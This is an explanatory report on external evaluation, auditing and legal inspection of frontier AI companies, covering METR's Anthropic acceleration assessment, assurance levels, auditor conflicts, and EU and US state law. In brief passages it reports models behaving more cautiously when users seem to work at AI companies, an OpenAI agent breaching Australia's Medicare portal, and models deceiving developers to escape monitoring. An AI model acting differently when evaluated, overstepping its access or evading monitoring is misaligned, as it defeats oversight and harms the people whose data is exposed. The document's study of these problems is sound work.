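If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

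An employee might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. Without such records, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Requiring confirmation of one person's account is reasonable because employees can be mistaken. But an employee with bad news may not want to talk if the company has to know about the conversation.

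### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

The most detailed account of a company's internal work to come from such access is about using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says Claude increasingly helps develop its successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, abilities could grow faster than people learn to control them, and outsiders who see only released products would find out late.

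METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, in a project that began before Amodei's pledge. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent roughly 28 person-weeks on the work. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, which was more access than METR had expected. METR could also learn when a model became available to most employees, which lets an evaluator place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on the company's scores.

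METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks, those that a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

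The estimate draws on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

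The interval allows for chance variation under one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing them would understate Anthropic's progress.

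There are other reasons for doubt. Anthropic's models now do so well on many of the benchmarks that the scores have little room to rise. Progress on easily graded tasks may not carry over to messier work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the results.

METR also guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that training compute, the usual explanation for faster progress, had not grown fast enough to account for the change. If the rate has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers this split substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

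METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress.

### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company did not want to give rivals confidential information that would speed up their work. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

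This is a good reason to keep some material secret, particularly for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but a less convincing one for redacting so much. OpenAI has since released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Mowshowitz calls the release an excellent sign. It suggests that a company can publish some measures of its progress without worrying too much about losing its lead.

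METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing but can't judge it themselves. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. This requires a lot of trust, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and even Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

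The access still revealed information that outsiders could not have obtained. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version that was less confident. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

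METR set out its objections to the public version in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers with only the public version could not have discovered this. Anthropic did not immediately comment when the reporters asked about the findings.

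### Complaints about limited access

OpenAI's critics mainly object that it has not given outside assessors the employee-level access Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but says the programme does not meet that pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Transluce also says that its own pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

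NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, who can point out what assessors have overlooked. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work, so they may never learn which questions to ask.

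One reason to keep assessors out of Slack is that messages contain personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety. Staff might also write less openly if outsiders could read everything. OpenAI could partly address these concerns by letting assessors search only the channels where staff discuss incidents.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The pilots go well beyond a short test before release. Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details. If that assessment comes with the same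 restrictions, OpenAI's argument that it is only starting will be harder to accept.

### Doubts about independence

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR is not independent of Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Part of his evidence that METR isn't independent is its own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

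One member of METR's assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the work and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. OpenAI's rules for its four assessors address such conflicts through disclosures and cooling-off periods.

METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties. In May it found the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it said that a public report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR more access after the May criticism. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That money could help with the staff shortage, but few people have both the right expertise and no friends at an AI company.

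Free use of models is a subtler form of dependence. METR uses the free access companies give it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing a company's goodwill could set back its other work. METR warns that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator in this position may soften its judgments even if the company applies no pressure.

### What depends on the owner's permission

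Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but METR had no power to insist on the check. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators as a way to verify promises to slow down, and how a company uses its computing power is one of the things a verifier would most want to see.

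His comparison with bank supervisors therefore goes too far. Supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them for asking about accounts it doesn't want examined. METR has previously denied that its work amounts to an audit or meaningful oversight of AI companies.

Access by permission works well for revealing unwelcome facts when the owner lets the evaluator publish them. METR had reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so its criticism of the company's public report is more believable than praise would have been. Such access works much less well for showing that nothing is wrong, because the owner can decline a request, choose which models to show or end the project, and a problem may lie in the part that nobody saw.

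An evaluator can reduce this weakness by publishing a record of what it asked for. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. Readers could then see if OpenAI had refused to share, for example, a test on which its newest model did badly. But an evaluator can't ask for a test it doesn't know exists, which is why conversations with employees matter so much.

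Having another team repeat the work would also help. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently check METR's central estimate, because the most important evidence is secret. Anthropic could invite a second group to examine the same evidence and reach its own estimate before seeing METR's. Anthropic would not have to publish anything that could help a rival, and if the two estimates agreed, the public would have more reason to trust the result. However, the second group would still see only what Anthropic chose to show it.

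## Who hires the auditor and how much assurance an audit gives

A test shows how a model behaved, while an audit has to support a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the auditor therefore needs criteria fixed in advance, a stated scope, and evidence that another auditor could check. The auditor must also be independent of the company and report how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

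Suppose somebody tests a model by having it summarize 500 sets of patient notes, and finds wrong doses in four of the summaries. The test becomes an audit if the tester has no stake in the company, compares the result with a limit set beforehand, and reports which version, filters and kinds of notes the work covered. If the limit were one summary with a wrong dose in every 200, the model would fail, because its rate is one in 125.

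Miles Brundage co-founded AVERI, the institute behind the double-blind test of Gemini, to make outside audits of leading AI companies normal practice. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor provides most of its money, though Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered it free use of their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organizations that would gain from more demand for outside assessment.

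### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Information | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; raw reasoning; word probabilities; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
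| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
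| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries turned up no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its own rules when it released the model. An AAL-3 auditor could account for the company's computing power well enough to rule out a large secret training run. An AAL-4 audit should catch even small secret runs at a company trying hard to hide them. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

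A high level does not mean a safe company, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that the safeguards are poor.

AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage among its first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 in its length and interviews. But METR relied on Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would have rerun some of the tests.

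Even a careful audit can mislead people who think it covers more than it does. For example, a company may tightly control its main product while its own staff use a version with far wider permissions. It may also protect its stored weights much less well than its API. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, including its decisions and its computing hardware.

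They also want a certificate to lapse when something important changes, but nobody has agreed what counts as important. For example, when Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology filter, an audit from the month before would have become outdated for a hospital, but perhaps not for a software company.

### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it examines has a reason to go easy on that company, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps only a little, since the auditor can still hope for repeat work. METR takes no fee but still depends on the companies for access.

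Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few leading AI companies. A firm that audited only six of them, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its revenue from each client. A big accounting firm could easily stay under the limit, but a specialist nonprofit, which may know much more about AI, probably couldn't.

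The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor, or draw one at random from an approved pool, so the auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the company. Companies would object to showing their secrets to a firm they had not vetted, but they could be allowed to reject a candidate for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. Finding enough auditors may be harder. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the team that built the model.

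A separate remedy is to change who pays, either by having the government fund audits or by having every large developer pay into a common fund. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the audited company, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Pooled funding does little if the company still picks the auditor, because the auditor still has to please the company.

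Accreditation would test auditors' competence and let the accrediting body exclude bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, with extra qualifications for specialties. Accreditation would help customers who can't judge an auditor themselves, but it would not remove the conflict of interest, which Enron's auditors had even though they were licensed accountants.

Rotation means replacing the auditor after a fixed time. It gives each auditor a reason to be thorough, because the next one may find what they missed. It also limits friendships between auditors and the company's staff. Chiodo worries about auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But a new team may need months to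 understand a company's systems, and AAL-3 depends on a lead auditor who stays for years. One compromise would be to keep the same audit firm but rotate the people it assigns.

Auditors might be more careful if people who relied on a negligent audit could sue them. But the threat of lawsuits could lead them to write narrower and vaguer reports, and a small nonprofit auditor could not survive a large claim. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow established good practice, while ensuring that injured people still have someone to sue. They also cite evidence from accounting that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally.

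Auditors also need oversight. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their audits and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, run privately so that it can pay enough to attract experts, but with standards approved by the government. They admit that conflicts of interest remain a problem in accounting despite these reforms.

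Assigning auditors and pooling their funding would together remove most of the conflict of interest. An oversight board could catch auditors who are lazy or lack the necessary skills. Accreditation is probably the easiest remedy to introduce, but it would change the least on its own.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits since July 2023 with few of these protections. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. It must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnic group:

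impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

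For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this test, and two employers could use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. An employer with no report on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have seen a bad result and kept it private.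 Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The published results are hard to interpret. Nearly all had ratios above 0.8, either because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results didn't publish. Hiding a bad result could be cheaper than publishing it, because fines of up to $1,500 a day come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

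The auditors also had trouble getting access. Most employers rent their tools, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the vendor's software or training data. The law puts its duties on employers, partly because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The responsible city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It had also failed to consult the city's technology office. It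 has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Some of this experience applies directly to leading AI models. If companies decide what an audit covers, they can leave out the parts most likely to fail, such as models that only their own staff use. If they publish the results themselves, they may withhold bad ones. A hospital that had to audit a rented model would, like a New York employer, be unable to inspect the vendor's system, so the model's owner should have to arrange the audit.

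Other problems were particular to New York and would not arise with the leading AI models. Everyone knows which companies build those models, so a missing audit would be obvious. But New York's auditors had an easier task in one respect, because they only had to calculate a few ratios with an agreed formula. There is no comparable formula for the danger that a model will help someone build a weapon.

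### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

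The accord set no dates, but the White House published deadlines on 3 December after its AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

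The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply. That could be useful if the auditor helps expose gaps early, but an auditor who helps write the standards would later be checking their own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for leaving out who may do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hired a firm for a brief test of one product could claim to have kept the pledge, as could a company that opened all its records for a year. Desai is especially concerned about firms that assess controls they helped design, and about customers who mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent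 quality checks.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and so would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms over research groups such as METR. Her criticism is still correct. She concedes that experience in assurance does not qualify someone to judge every part of an AI system, and warns that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers.

### The objection that there is little to audit against

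*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk that people will lose control of AI. An accountant can check a company's revenue because accountants largely agree on how to measure it. AI companies make no comparably precise claims about whether their models might resist human control, and there is no agreed way to find out. A model may do well on tests of its behaviour because it learned to pass them during training.

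Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer show in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, so an auditor may not notice.

Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. She would prefer outside groups to investigate risks as scientists do and to publish as much of their evidence as possible. AI companies could then learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists with less to gain from rapid progress could help develop standards. Readers could also tell which evaluators did good work, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one.

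Auditors can already check many things that do not depend on this unsettled science, such as whether a company followed its own release rules, guards its weights properly, and gives customers the model it tested. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no detailed, generally accepted criteria for auditing leading AI systems, but they would start by auditing companies against such claims and their own policies. An audit against weak policies is worth little, but it would at least reveal broken promises.

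Companies also will not let evaluators publish everything, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. When evidence has to stay secret, someone outside the company still needs to vouch for it, so it again matters who chose and paid that person.

Cotra's argument is persuasive about loss of control, because nobody today has the knowledge that a certificate would imply. It is much less persuasive about security and record-keeping, which auditors in other industries have checked for decades.

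### Audits that protect the company

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of assessment could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change what employers do. An employer there could post excellent audit results for a tool that discriminates by age, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

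According to Brundage and colleagues, one advantage of audits is that they can support a company in court and help its customers show that they took reasonable care. But using audits as legal evidence could also hurt the public. Suppose a model gives a patient the wrong dose, and its owner defends itself with a favourable audit that tested whether the model helps with cyberattacks. A judge or jury without technical training might give that audit more weight than it deserves.

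What an audit covers also matters. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They don't give unfair treatment of particular groups its own category, and they deliberately leave out slower changes such as people losing skills. Patients and job applicants might choose different subjects if they had a say.

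These dangers are a reason to limit how a company can use an audit. Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state its scope, its assurance level and anything the company refused to show the auditor. Lawmakers could also specify that passing an audit does not protect a company from claims about matters the auditor never examined. The owner could then use its cyberattack audit in a case about cyberattacks, but not to defend itself against the patient's claim.

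## Legal rights of inspection and mandatory audits

A regulator with legal powers can demand records or access to the model itself and fine a company that refuses, which an evaluator invited by the company cannot do. The European Union has had such powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and Illinois will require the largest developers to have yearly audits from 2028. The US federal government examines some models before release under voluntary rules that it has not published. In June 2026 it also used export controls to take two models off the market.

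### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, along with any other information it needs to check that they comply. It must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline.

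If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

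That wording does not mention weights, and source code does not show what a model has learned. But "further appropriate technical means" could reasonably cover white-box tests on the owner's servers. An owner might dispute that, and the EU's courts would then have to decide.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

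Article 78 obliges everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Act does not require the Commission to publish evaluation findings, so the public may learn of an evaluation only if it leads to a fine or a recall. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short to judge how readily it will use them. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

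A hospital cannot use any of these powers itself. Article 53 gives companies that build products on a model a narrower right, to get documentation describing what the model can and cannot do. A European hospital that wrote its own software around a model, as Stanford's did, might qualify. But the documentation need not reveal trade secrets, and it would not explain why a particular summary gave the wrong dose.

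### Outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models before release. They can skip this if the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

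The code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not specify what that includes. Charnock and colleagues explain that access may count as appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. The best-practice standard depends on what companies already do, so if the better companies offer little more than queries, a company that offers only queries can claim to meet it.

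The code has stronger provisions for research after release. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its raw reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly and not misusing personal data. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. However, each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so researchers with questions a company finds awkward may still have trouble getting access.

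### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders stronger rights, but it covers online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them.

Article 37 requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit every year. The service must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company then publishes the report without its confidential parts.

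Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets regulators demand data and explanations of how a service's algorithms work. It also lets researchers vetted by a regulator obtain data to study systemic risks. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

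For a chatbot, this kind of access could include usage logs, which outside testers lack. A vetted researcher could request a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, and count the failures.

In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service had forbidden researchers to collect that data automatically. In the United States, researchers facing such terms would have had to hope that a court wouldn't enforce them.

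Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends partly on how people reach it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. At the start of 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. A chatbot can also come under the Act as part of a platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its built-in chatbot, Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people. It also ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

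### Three US state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each put their main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report certain incidents to the state. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027.

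| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

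These laws address catastrophic risks. In Illinois, for example, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing something like a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The risk that a model would give one wrong dose in each of a thousand hospitals would not qualify, even if far more than 50 patients could be harmed.

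All three laws let developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and only state officials can enforce them. Outsiders can still compare a developer's conduct with its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and interpreted the framework differently. The group had no right to see the internal records that might have settled the dispute, and only California's attorney general could take the company to court.

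### What SB 315 gives auditors and the public

Illinois's audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a shift from relying on developers' own reports to verifying them.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor depends on the developer for next year's contract. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, neither may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the result.

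The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

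The senate's text does not mention weights, interviews or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that some of these are necessary, but the auditor's job is to check whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means following its own framework. The auditor can ask to see the results of retraining tests if the framework requires them before release, but has little basis for demanding more than queries if the framework requires only those.

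The auditor's report must describe the methods used, the information reviewed, any serious departures from the law's requirements, and the state of the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as possible without revealing the protected information, and keep the removed text for five years.

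The state also receives the redacted copy, so officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. They can read the company's justification, but the senate's text gives them no clear right to the full report. The public can't use freedom-of-information requests to get incident reports, auditors' notes or any unredacted report that officials do obtain, because the text exempts them. From 2029 the state will publish yearly statistics on incidents without naming the companies.

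The penalties may be too small to matter much. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine for skipping one could be smaller than the cost of the audit. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

States are also trying to ensure that there are competent auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California measures, one to develop standards for auditors and the other to ban anyone not on a state register from conducting AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California will need to define "audit" carefully, or the ban could apply to small research groups that publish their own tests.

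### The Medicare breach and reporting deadlines

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

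Illinois's 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied in this case, where the delay was about three months. In the senate's text, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's law, which was already in force in June, uses much the same definition.

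Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to a US state. Illinois officials can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the text does not mention foreign governments or victims. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it doesn't know the breach happened.

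The reporting deadline also runs from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that discovered a June breach in September could report it in September and still be on time. Reporting deadlines stop companies from delaying reports of incidents they know about, but they don't help when monitoring misses an incident. They could even discourage a company from looking carefully for incidents, unless an auditor also checks the monitoring.

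The EU's code of practice covers a wider range of harm. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. That would not have helped Australia directly either. The missing rule is a duty to tell victims promptly, whatever country they are in. Australia could impose that duty on companies that do business there.

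### Early access for the US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework under which AI companies would let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers, and the tests used to decide this may be classified. The leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in August. Six of them signed a separate safety accord in September.

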